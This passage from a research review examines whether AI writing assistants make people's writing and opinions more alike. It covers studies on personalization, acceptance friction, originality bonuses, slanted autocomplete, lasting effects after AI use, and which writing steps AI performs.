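Inoshita and colleagues conclude that specific prompts can turn homogenization into diversification. In their data, argument depth did vary more after AI rewrote the students' essays with specific instructions, but the wider spread could come from the model rather than from the students' own differences. Essays that AI wrote from scratch also varied more in depth than the students' originals (a standard deviation of 0.35, against 0.27), and the rewritten essays had nearly the same average and spread as those AI essays.

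The spread of scores also doesn't measure how much the essays' content varies. Two essays can both score 3 for depth but make unrelated arguments, or score 2 and 4 but make the same argument. If the model added the same counterargument to every essay about the Electoral College, this measure might not detect it.

The fall in the variation in cohesion is easier to interpret. When the model was simply asked to improve the essays, the least cohesive third rose from an average score of 2.09 to 4.07, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. A teacher would probably welcome most of this change, since the weaker essays had errors and disconnected paragraphs.

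Everyone in a condition had the same prompt, so the study doesn't directly test what happens when students use different ones. Its figures imply that using different prompts would hardly help to keep cohesion varied. If a third of the students had used each prompt, the standard deviation for cohesion would have been about 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the originals, because all three prompts led to nearly the same average. The students also never interacted with the model. If they had, they might have rejected some of its changes.

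### Personalization

Personalized suggestions, like those in Gmail, should at least make set phrases more varied. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a participant who always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting and wished the software would remember it. The email tool developed in the study lets people save such preferences and apply them to later emails. In a test with 16 people, it produced better-rated drafts than a standard chatbot interface and made repeated tasks faster. These results don't show whether different people's emails became less alike.

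*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) comes closer to testing diversity. The researchers had 331 people write a marketing campaign for an imaginary lab-grown meat company. Everyone first took personality and creativity tests and had an interview with a chatbot about their work. Each person was then randomly given a generic assistant, one with their own profile, or one with someone else's. All three assistants used GPT-4o.

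The researchers scored each campaign by using a model to extract its main themes, then measuring how far these were from the average of all the campaigns. A higher score means a less typical campaign.

| Assistant | Average distance from the typical campaign |
|---|---|
| Generic | 53.7 |
| The writer's own profile | 52.3 |
| Someone else's profile | 56.5 |
| AI alone, without a person | 31.8 |

Personalization therefore did not make campaigns less typical overall, although it improved their quality. The differences between the three assistants are well within the margin of error. AI alone scored much lower, which suggests that people added a good deal of variety even when they used a generic assistant.

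The result was different among the best third of the campaigns. In that group, people whose assistant had their own profile scored 20.5 points higher than people with a generic assistant (p = 0.002), and people whose assistant had someone else's profile scored 15.5 points higher (p = 0.02). If this holds up, profiles may help mainly by differing from one another, much as Wan and Kalman's random plots did, rather than by fitting the writer.

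But this is weaker evidence than the overall result. Personalization also affected which campaigns reached the top third, so the people compared there were no longer randomly assigned. Campaigns can also be far from the average and still resemble each other.

A simpler kind of personalization is to let people work in their own language. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native English speakers with AI help chose to use it in their native language, and the AI then translated their metaphors into English. The average similarity of metaphors was 0.442 among native English speakers, 0.427 among non-native speakers who used English, and 0.421 among those who used their own language. The trend across the three groups was significant, but most of it came from the difference between native and non-native speakers. The difference between the two non-native groups was small, and people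 chose which language to use, so the benefit of working in one's own language is uncertain.

Making a group's writing more varied is also different from preserving each person's voice. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure for voice, the Idiolect Erasure Rate. A program learns to recognize each author from their original messages, and the rate is how many percentage points its accuracy falls after an assistant rewrites them. If the program identified 80% of authors before and 50% after, the rate would be 30. The rate depends on the program and the messages as well as the assistant, so results from different studies may not be comparable.

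The two measures could move in opposite directions. If a tool gave every writer a random persona, a shy accountant might be assigned the joking persona, Carlos. The group's texts would become more varied, but the accountant's colleagues might no longer recognize his emails. A tool that learned from his old emails would avoid this, but it might keep suggesting what he has written before. Kelley and colleagues warn that heavy personalization could, over time, limit how much people explore original ideas. Their participants worked with the assistant for about 19 minutes on average, which is too short to test this.

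## The effort of requesting and accepting a suggestion

A suggestion that everyone sees makes texts more alike mainly when many people accept it. As in the earlier calculation for Buschek and colleagues' emails, the chance that two people accept matching suggestions is a²m, where a is the acceptance rate and m is the chance that two accepted suggestions match. Because a is squared, halving the acceptance rate cuts matches to a quarter. With the 70% acceptance rate in Padmakumar and He's experiment, and m set at 20% for illustration, the chance of a match is 9.8%. Halving the acceptance rate reduces it to about 2.5%, while halving m reduces it to 4.9%. Acceptance friction, meaning any time, effort or thought that the interface requires before a suggestion enters the text, could therefore reduce matches more than a proportionally equal improvement in the variety of suggestions.

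The formula assumes that the two people decide independently, which is unlikely if some suggestions appeal to nearly everyone. If everyone accepts the same half of the suggestions and rejects the rest, a is 0.5, but both people accept a suggestion half the time, not a quarter of the time. If friction leads everyone to give up the same half of what they used to accept, matches fall only by half. The formula also assumes that m stays the same. If friction mainly discourages people from accepting unusual suggestions, the ones they still accept will be more conventional, and m will rise.

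### Why people accept suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion about social media. Whenever the writers paused, an assistant had offered text that argued either for or against social media. The interviewer replayed each session and stopped at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking.

Most people accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some did so if it merely didn't contradict them. One said the sentences they accepted "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically". Several admired the polished prose, and one took the vocabulary as a sign of expertise. People also found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to compose one. Some saw the suggestion as a default to keep unless they objected to it. One came to trust the assistant so much that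 they began pressing Tab before they had finished reading the suggestion.

If writers accept suggestions they only loosely agree with, many of them can end up using the same sentence. For example, nearly anyone can accept a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, even someone who had been about to describe a chess club or a cousin in Lagos.

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar editor. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one, probably because they spent much of their time reading and judging suggestions. Essays contained 4.4 more words about a topic, such as loneliness, for each additional suggestion on that topic, and people had typed about two of those words themselves.

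The a²m formula leaves out this influence on what people type. Two of the interviewees even rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so they still wrote about the assistant's topic. But some of the correlation probably comes from the writer's influence on the suggestions. The model bases its suggestions on the text so far, so a person who is already writing about loneliness will get more suggestions about it.

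### Giving a reason before accepting

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether having to give a reason makes people more selective. Students in a university data science course wrote short data analysis proposals, and GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions for revision. Four were sound, and the researchers had the model put flaws in the other four, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant data source.

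The main comparison included 129 students. The researchers randomly assigned 65 to accept or reject each suggestion with a click, and 64 to also write a short reason for each decision.

| | Click only | Click and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions was highly significant. The difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance, and the difference in accepting all eight was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Another 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did, so requiring a separate click for each one seems to have had very little effect by itself.

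Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. The trial therefore can't show whether the reasons mattered or only the extra time.

Tao and colleagues measured discernment rather than collective diversity. When students had to write reasons, overall acceptance fell from 73% to about 64%, which would mean 24% fewer matches under the a²m formula. But these students also agreed more about which suggestions to accept. If the chance that two students both accept a suggestion is calculated separately for sound and flawed suggestions and then averaged, it falls by only about 16%. Half the suggestions were also deliberately bad, far more than in ordinary use. If all of them had been sound, having to give a reason would probably not have reduced acceptance at all. Two students advised to cite the same real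 theory, for example, would probably both have cited it.

### Effort before the AI writes

Friction can also come earlier, when someone requests text. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people prompt a chatbot to write short stories about sets of three nouns. With an ordinary send button, the median prompt was 15 words long. They also tested two ways of making prompts of under 150 words harder to send. The median rose to 35 words when people had to hold the button down, for up to a minute if the prompt was very short, and to 49 words when they had to move a slider up and down, as many as 225 times.

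People also felt more strongly that the stories were their own when they used the delay or the slider. On a 100-point scale, the median ownership rating was 28 with the ordinary button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the difference. With each obstacle, 16 of the 29 people sent their prompt without changing its length after they first ran into the obstacle. Most of them simply waited or moved the slider.

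In a follow-up experiment with 30 other people, the tool also showed questions to help them expand their prompts, such as how the characters' relationship influences the story. With the delay or the slider, the median prompt length rose to about 150 words, but participants felt no more ownership of their stories than those who hadn't seen the questions.

A longer prompt should make a story less like other people's if the extra details are the writer's own, but it may not help if a model has asked everyone for the same kinds of details. Joshi and Vogel measured ownership, effort and how closely each story followed its prompt, but did not compare different people's stories.

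In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose that the writer build the assistant's answer. After requesting a revision, the writer sees an empty text box with a few predicted words or short phrases, as on a phone keyboard, and picks or types each part. In their example, the assistant offers a writer revising a Wikipedia article about a book "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". She notices that all three exaggerate, rereads the article and types "a structured" instead.

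They suggest describing such interfaces by an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = information in the system's output ÷ information in the user's input

Information here means entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Clicking "accept" on a whole paragraph supplies at most one bit, because it answers a yes-or-no question. Choosing among three equally likely options 50 times supplies about 79 bits, so the ratio is much lower. But a person who always taps the first option supplies almost no information, no matter how many times they tap.

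Arnold and Kim tried their designs only informally, so the effects on ownership and diversity are unknown. The interface is essentially a predictive keyboard, and such a keyboard made people's writing more predictable in the photo caption experiment. Using the interface would probably still preserve more of the writer's choices than accepting a whole revision at once.

*Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) presents an extreme form of friction in a browser game. A small model predicts the player's next word, and if the player uses that word, the game shows a warning or, in the harder version, rejects it. The study examined when 74 players tried to use the forbidden words rather than how diverse their writing was.

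### Showing people how much they have borrowed

Another approach is to let people accept suggestions freely but show them how much of the AI's text they have used. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) first measured how much a suggestion affects people's wording. Forty-seven people read an O. Henry short story and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Any two texts about the same story share some words, so the researchers compared every response with the suggestion for that task, even if the writer had not seen it.

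In the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer, and seeing it raised word overlap from 0.104 to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the creative task, the suggestion was a list of points and a proposed structure, and overlap rose only from 0.082 to 0.087, which could be due to chance. Outlines may leave people freer than complete answers do, but the tasks also differed, which could explain the result.

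Welzel and Vincent built an editor with bars that show, as people type, how closely their draft matches any AI text they have consulted. Of the four students who tried it, one tried to lower the bars, but another concluded from them that "I could rely more on it", so a display that warns people about relying on AI can also encourage them to rely on it more.

The bars show similarity to the AI's text, not to other people's, so they would look the same whether a writer copied a suggestion that everyone saw or one that nobody else saw.

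### A friction experiment that measured diversity

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared texts by different people. In the study, 398 people each wrote at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, using summaries of the same four sources. One group wrote alone, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group used Engage-to-Unlock, a chatbot that began as a tutor and offered an ordinary writing mode only once the person's draft contained a position and a supporting argument. The fourth group, recruited later, also started with the tutor but got the writing mode at times copied from the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written.

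| Group | Share of essay copied word for word from the AI | Spread of the group's essays |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.179 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 47% | 0.188 |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 27% | 0.187 |
| Unlocked by time | 25% | 0.188 |
| Essays by the AI alone | – | 0.065 |

The spread is the average squared distance between each essay's embedding and its group's average, so a higher number means more diversity. Engage-to-Unlock reduced copying by about 42%, but it didn't make the essays more diverse. The essays written with the ordinary chatbot were no more alike than the unaided ones, so on this measure there was no homogenization for friction to reduce.

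The measure could have hidden some convergence. If 47% of a group's essays came entirely from the AI and the rest from people working alone, the study's figures imply that variation within those two clusters would contribute about 0.125 to the spread, and the distance between them at least 0.043. The total would be at least about 0.168, which is at most about 6% below the spread of the unaided essays, even though nearly half the group had submitted very similar texts. Partial adoption can keep diversity high in Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the same reason. The essays written with the ordinary chatbot were closer to the AI's own essays than the other groups' essays were, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

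It is also unclear why people copied less. The two groups with a delay copied about equally, so having to earn the writing mode made little difference to copying. But both groups started with the tutor and sent it more than three-quarters of their prompts, even though many could have switched, so they may have copied less because the tutor gave them less text worth copying.

### Rewarding originality

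In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) kept the tool the same and changed what people were trying to achieve. In one experiment, 200 people planned a short story for up to five minutes without AI, then had 20 minutes to write 250–350 words. In the other, 400 people had nine minutes to write a 100–125 word pitch for a digital camera, using a list of its features.

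The researchers randomly gave half the people in each experiment a GPT-5 mini chat assistant and told them to use it at least once. They also offered half the people, with and without AI, a bonus for originality that only the top 2–25% of entries would earn. They offered everyone else a bonus for technical quality, with no limit on how many could earn it. In the story experiment, quality meant clear organization and correct grammar, spelling and punctuation. In the pitch experiment, it meant clear writing and complete, accurate information.

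Most people who could use AI asked it for at least one complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches). These drafts were very similar to each other, and many stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then edited the drafts or asked for changes, and their final texts were much more varied. On average, the embedding measures showed 43% more similarity between first drafts than between final texts.

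Even so, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons across seven embedding models, both experiments and both bonuses. The statistical tests accounted for each text being part of many pairs. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made pitches significantly more diverse on six of the seven embedding measures. Stories were also more diverse on most measures, but none of the differences was significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 people. The bonus did not make AI-assisted texts as diverse as unaided ones in either experiment.

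People with the originality bonus kept using the assistant but copied less from it. In a typical pitch, 67% of the three-word phrases came from the AI, compared with 87% among people with the quality bonus. If every pitch were typical, the chance that two phrases from different pitches both came from the AI would be the square of the AI's share, so it would be about 41% lower with the originality bonus.

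Story writers who copied less from the AI than the median wrote stories about as diverse as those written without AI, while those who copied more wrote stories that were more alike. But people chose how much to copy, so other differences between them could explain this. Those who copied more also had more experience with AI, so experience may not teach people to get more original results from it. Putting more effort into prompts didn't clearly help either. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, without a matching gain in diversity.

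The originality bonus slightly lowered the pitches' technical quality, as scored by a GPT-6 model. But among pitches with the same quality score, those written for the bonus were still more varied, so careless writing can't explain the whole gain in diversity.

Some of the gain may instead come from the bonus for quality, which rewarded people for covering the camera's features and so encouraged them to repeat the same list. The unaided pitches also differed between the two bonuses on three of the seven measures. Only the originality bonus was competitive, so the experiment can't separate wanting to be original from wanting to win. Jo and Raghavan suggest that teachers could give marks for originality and personal voice, which would be simpler than restricting AI, but a keyboard maker can't do this.

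### Who bears the effort

The friction in these experiments caused fairly mild discomfort, though people who dislike it may still switch to a tool without it. Joshi and Vogel found that median frustration on a 100-point scale was 1 with the ordinary button, 6 with the slider and 10 with the delay. People using Engage-to-Unlock reported that writing took more effort than those using the ordinary chatbot reported, but they didn't spend significantly longer on the study's tasks overall. However, these people were in a paid study. Someone with forty emails to answer might be less patient with a slider.

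People can also treat friction as a formality. Many of the students' reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were as brief as "worth adding", and some students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. Those who wrote reasons but still accepted all eight spent a median of about 15 seconds on each. Only 14 of the students who rejected the made-up theory mentioned a factual problem with it. This was a single class activity, and people would probably put even less thought into their reasons if a program asked for them every day.

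A more serious problem is that friction may be least helpful to the people who rely most on suggestions. Tao and colleagues warn that friction may mostly benefit students who already know the subject, since a student who has never heard of a theory can't easily tell that it is fake. They also cite a survey of 156 students in Pakistan, in which 35% said they accepted AI suggestions for academic writing in English without evaluating them critically. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Picton and colleagues (2025), who found that people who had struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale.

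Second-language writers could lose some of the convenience of suggestions and also have to write their reasons in the language they find difficult. But exempting them from friction altogether could leave the most homogenization in place, since non-native speakers relied on suggestions more than native speakers did in Buschek and colleagues' email experiment.

As a compromise, a tool could keep spelling and grammar corrections to a single click and require more effort only for suggestions that add a claim, an example or a new sentence. Accepting a suggested argument may replace the writer's own point in a way that correcting a verb ending does not. None of these experiments tested this compromise, and a tool would sometimes misclassify its suggestions, especially when a clumsy phrase was also the most personal one in the text.

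## Slanted suggestions, opinions and later unaided writing

A suggestion that adds a claim often takes a side too. If a model takes the same side with everyone, people's texts tend to move toward that side, and several experiments have found that their opinions do as well. A group's average position can shift in this way without convergence, which is a reduction in the differences between its members.

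For example, suppose a reader scores the five people's essays on money and happiness by their stance, from 0 (money never leads to happiness) to 10 (it always does).

| Writer | Alone | Suggestions argue yes | Suggestions favor the middle | Suggestions back the writer's own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bookkeeper | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Farmer | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Student | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
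| Nurse | 9 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Average difference between two writers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

When the suggestions favor yes, everyone moves up a point and the differences between them stay the same. Suggestions that favor the middle leave the average at 5 but halve the differences, similar to what Abdulhai and colleagues found among heavy users, whose essays were more neutral. Suggestions that favor each side's own view push the two sides further apart. A slant can also shift the average and reduce differences at the same time. If it pulled everyone halfway to 9, the average would rise to 7 and the differences would halve.

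So a model that avoids taking sides could make people's stances more alike than a partisan one would. These scores measure only stance, though, and the essays could still become more alike in wording or argument.

Most experiments on slanted suggestions report only averages or shares, but their figures sometimes allow a rough estimate of the spread.

### Positive and negative phrases in reviews

Suggestions can be slanted without anyone intending it. For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos trained a phrase keyboard on Yelp restaurant reviews, using equal numbers of reviews with each star rating. They compared its suggestions with what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, judges found the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant.

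The researchers then gave 38 people a keyboard that could slant its suggestions positive or negative. Each person reviewed two restaurants they had found better than average and two they had found worse. The keyboard generated 400 candidate phrases at a time and favored the more positive or more negative ones that were still reasonably likely to come next. The instructions called the phrases "shortcuts" so that people wouldn't read them as hints about what to say.

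Raters scored the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. The difference was about three-quarters as large as the effect of one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant. Negative content didn't differ significantly between the two, perhaps because even the negative keyboard's phrases were slightly positive on average. Nobody wrote without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much either keyboard changed what people would have written alone.

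Arnold and colleagues did not test for convergence. The standard deviation of the positive scores was 0.67 with the positive keyboard and 0.61 with the negative one, a difference too small to mean much with 76 reviews in each group.

People also made more favorable comments about the positive keyboard. A company that relied on user feedback might therefore keep the slant.

### An assistant that argues one side

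In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. Of these, 507 wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491 people). In a sample the researchers checked, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

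Another 500 people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 points, or half a standard deviation.

Haste accounted for some of the shift, which was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting a suggestion, and about a quarter of participants accepted none at all.

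After writing, everyone took a survey. In the group with the favorable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On a numeric scale, opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favorable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These shifts were less than half the size of the effect on the posts, so people seem to have written things they didn't fully believe. The survey came in the same session, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

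The range of opinion appears to have barely narrowed. Among people who wrote alone, survey answers split almost evenly between yes, no and undecided, so two random people would give different answers about 67% of the time. With 45% answering yes, that chance could still be as high as 65%.

Opposite slants might even have increased the spread of opinions in the posts. If half of a population used the favorable assistant and half the critical one, the standard deviation of their positions would be about 12% larger than if everyone wrote alone, assuming that opinions within each half varied as much as they do among people writing alone. Jakesch and colleagues did not report whether this was true. Giving people different sources of suggestions could therefore increase variety by dividing them into camps, which is probably not the kind of variety most people want.

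Few people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the slant said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

### Warnings and plain information

People tend to miss the slant, so the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays, some with biased autocomplete. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

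People's attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised Williams-Ceci because warnings and debriefings have protected people against misinformation in other research.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the new information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain why they changed people's minds. If so, reading the same arguments as ordinary text would probably change minds less than getting them as suggestions while writing.

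One possible reason slanted suggestions can shift writers' opinions is that people partly work out what they think from what they have said, an idea called self-perception theory. Someone who has just written a paragraph against the death penalty with such suggestions may conclude that they oppose it. Jakesch and colleagues discuss this explanation for their results. In their experiment, posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should have built up gradually. If the theory is right, a tool might influence opinions more by offering an argument as the writer's next sentence than by showing it beside the text.

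The paper describes attitudes as converging toward the AI's position, meaning that the average attitude moved closer to the AI's. People's attitudes did not necessarily become more like each other's. A shift can matter a great deal even without any loss of diversity. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

### Which writers a slant moves

An average can also hide large differences in how people respond to the same slant. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) had 14 people in India review two films each, the first unaided and the second with phrases suggested by GPT-2. The researchers had trained one version of the model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. The writers rated each film beforehand, thought aloud as they wrote, and later explained their decisions while watching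 a recording of the session.

Most of the people who were persuaded already had opinions not too far from the suggestions. One writer, who had given a film 5 out of 10, began with mild praise but got negative suggestions and ended up finding reasons why the film was bad. The writer wrongly thought the suggestions reflected what people on the internet said about the film, and said the review would have been more positive without them.

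People mostly rejected or reversed suggestions that were far from their own opinion. One person accepted most of a suggested compliment but changed the last word from "interesting" to "tiresome". Another, who had found a film "okay-ish", got so annoyed by the constant praise in the suggestions that they wrote a harsher sentence than they might have otherwise.

If this pattern is common, a one-sided slant could widen disagreement. Suppose suggestions favoring yes move the farmer from 5 to 7 and the student from 7 to 8, and the other three writers don't move. The average rises from 5 to 5.6, and the average difference between two writers rises from 4.0 to 4.2. If the bus driver also argues back and moves from 1 to 0, the average difference rises to 4.6 instead. Jakesch and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, but 14 film reviewers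 are too few to show how often a slant backfires.

The researchers also saw reviewers drop a phrase they had planned in favor of a suggested one, but never saw a reviewer abandon an idea they had already formed. Reviewers who had no idea ready were more open to suggestions. One of them saw a suggestion that the writing was "pretty good" and wrote instead that the film's writing was "weird". Like two of the people interviewed for *Reactive Writers*, that reviewer kept their own opinion but took the topic from the model.

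Reviews written with suggestions also used stock phrases. Two people reviewing different films both wrote that the acting was "top-notch". Another person, writing without suggestions, discussed how a film's dialogue revealed the characters' insecurities, but with suggestions wrote only "The acting was flat and the writing was terrible" about a second film. But that person had liked the first film much more, and everyone wrote with suggestions second, so tiredness or a duller film could explain some of the change. The study did not measure how similar the reviews were.

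### Suggestions that go against stereotypes

A slant can make texts more varied if it goes against what most people would write. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had people write seven short stories each on their phones, from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday." Of the 414 people analysed, 74 wrote without suggestions and 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time. For each story, the researchers set the model either to follow stereotypes, for instance by making a doctor a man, or to go against them.

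In some scenarios, suggestions that went against stereotypes significantly increased the share of stories that did so. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that went against the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. The effects were less clear for personality traits, such as whether a character was trustworthy.

Baumler and Daumé report these shares rather than how similar the stories were. But when a story can go only one of two ways, the share determines the variety:

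chance that two stories differ = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of stories that go against the stereotype, among those that specify the trait. Suppose 10% of stories that specify a president's gender make the president a woman, and suggestions raise this to 30%. The chance that two of these stories differ on the president's gender then rises from 18% to 42%. It would peak at 50% with an even split. Stereotypical stories always remained the majority, so any increase in the others made the group more varied on that trait. The stories could still have become more alike in other ways, because everyone was using the same model.

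An ordinary keyboard would probably have less effect, because the suggestions here all went the same way within a story. People also relied on them heavily, and 28.5% of those who had them saw a warning because they had written more than 90% of a story by tapping suggestions. Smart Compose never suggests a gendered pronoun, which avoids adding to the stereotype but leaves the writer's own assumptions in place.

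### Writing after the tool is gone

If AI changes how people think, their writing could stay similar even after they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students over a week, and again a month later. Unlike the studies of slanted suggestions, this one used ordinary ChatGPT, with no deliberate slant, and measured how similar different people's answers were.

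Each day, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for a common object, such as a brick, and then proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 students could use GPT-4 and 30 continued alone. Everyone worked alone again on day 7, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey.

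The table shows the average embedding similarity of the listed uses.

| | Alone throughout | ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the convergence disappeared as soon as the students lost ChatGPT. The difference between the groups fell from about 0.13 to 0.03, and for the product ideas it fell from about 0.11 to 0.02. Most of the boost to creativity also disappeared on day 7. But on day 30, the former ChatGPT users' answers were more alike than the other group's by 0.06. Liu and colleagues report this difference as highly significant and conclude that homogenization outlasts the boost to creativity.

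The evidence that ChatGPT had a lasting effect is weak. Such an effect should have been strongest on day 7, the day after the students stopped using ChatGPT, yet the difference between the groups was twice as large on day 30. On a map of the answers' meanings, the two groups covered equal areas on day 7, and the former ChatGPT users covered a smaller area only on day 30. The day 30 result is also based on only one object, and the paper describes no correction for each student's answers appearing in many of the compared pairs.

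The length of the lists might also explain some of the difference. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users listed uses in 5.4 categories on average, compared with 4.3 for the others. If their lists were longer, this could have raised the similarity scores, and people who name more uses also have more chances to name the same ones. A week of practice with ChatGPT may also have led some of them to keep using it during the month, in which case the day 30 results don't show the effect of a month without it.

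Some evidence suggests that people's own writing is unaffected while they use a tool. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the phrases people typed themselves were about as repetitive with InstructGPT as without it. Baumler and Daumé also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which explanations of an AI's suggestions made people's bids for rental housing more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once the AI was gone.

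These results don't necessarily conflict with a lasting effect. Padmakumar and He's writers used each model only briefly and could let it supply the stock phrases, while Liu and colleagues' students worked with ChatGPT for five days and then had to come up with everything themselves. Someone who has seen ChatGPT list uses for a brick, a pen and other objects may learn what kinds of answers it gives and look for the same kinds of uses for a sponge. It is less clear that this would carry over to a personal essay, where people can draw on their own experiences.

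## Whether AI plans, drafts or revises

A writer who accepts five suggested sentences in a twenty-sentence essay has fifteen of their own. If they ask a chatbot to rewrite the essay, it can change all twenty. The order of the steps also matters, because the last edit can remove what made the text different. In the invented example about money and happiness, the bookkeeper might draft a paragraph about rich clients who phone at midnight, and a final AI edit might replace them with "financial anxiety". If AI had supplied the outline and she had written the final version, she could have included the phone calls.

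### One human role in a chain of AI steps

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* tests this most directly. Its experiment split story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo did each step, working from the story prompt and the previous step's output. People did all six steps for some stories, and AI did all six for others. For the rest, people did only the planning, the drafting, both reviews or both revisions, and AI did the other steps.

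The study included 333 writers and 427 stories. Each chain could produce three stories (the draft and two revisions), so the comparisons use about 24 chains per condition. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing how each was made. The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus a story's average embedding similarity to other stories from the same prompt and condition.

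Stories that people wrote without AI were much more diverse than all-AI stories (0.53 against 0.19), but readers found them less creative (4.35 against 5.10). The chains with one human role fell in between on diversity:

| What people did | Diversity of final stories | Change since first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Revised | 0.401 | +0.23 |
| Planned | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Drafted | 0.278 | −0.08 |
| Reviewed | 0.214 | about +0.02 |

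Having a human plan the story closed roughly half the gap between all-AI and all-human stories, even though the plan could be as short as 60 words and AI did everything after it.

First drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft. AI then revised both kinds of story twice. The reported changes imply that the human-planned stories lost about a third of their lead in diversity over all-AI stories, while the human-drafted ones lost more than half. The paper describes the benefit of human drafting as largely erased, which slightly overstates the loss, because those stories were still significantly more diverse than all-AI ones.

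The way AI revises may explain the difference. The researchers had another model, Grok 4.6, classify what each contributor did to the plot in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrasing made up 44% of the AI's operations. People more often dropped a plot element (14% of their operations) or changed its role in the story (8%). If AI revisers mostly keep the plot and change the wording, a person's original plot will survive. Someone drafting from an AI plan contributes more through the wording, and the plot they start with may resemble those in other chains. In two of the all-AI chains, for example, the story was about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

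Human reviewers added almost no diversity, probably because the AI decided what to do with their comments. They also enjoyed the work less than people who wrote drafts.

Human revisers added the most diversity, but they worked on each story twice, and nobody edited it after them. The experiment can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of editing last. A test in which a person revises a story and AI then polishes it would help.

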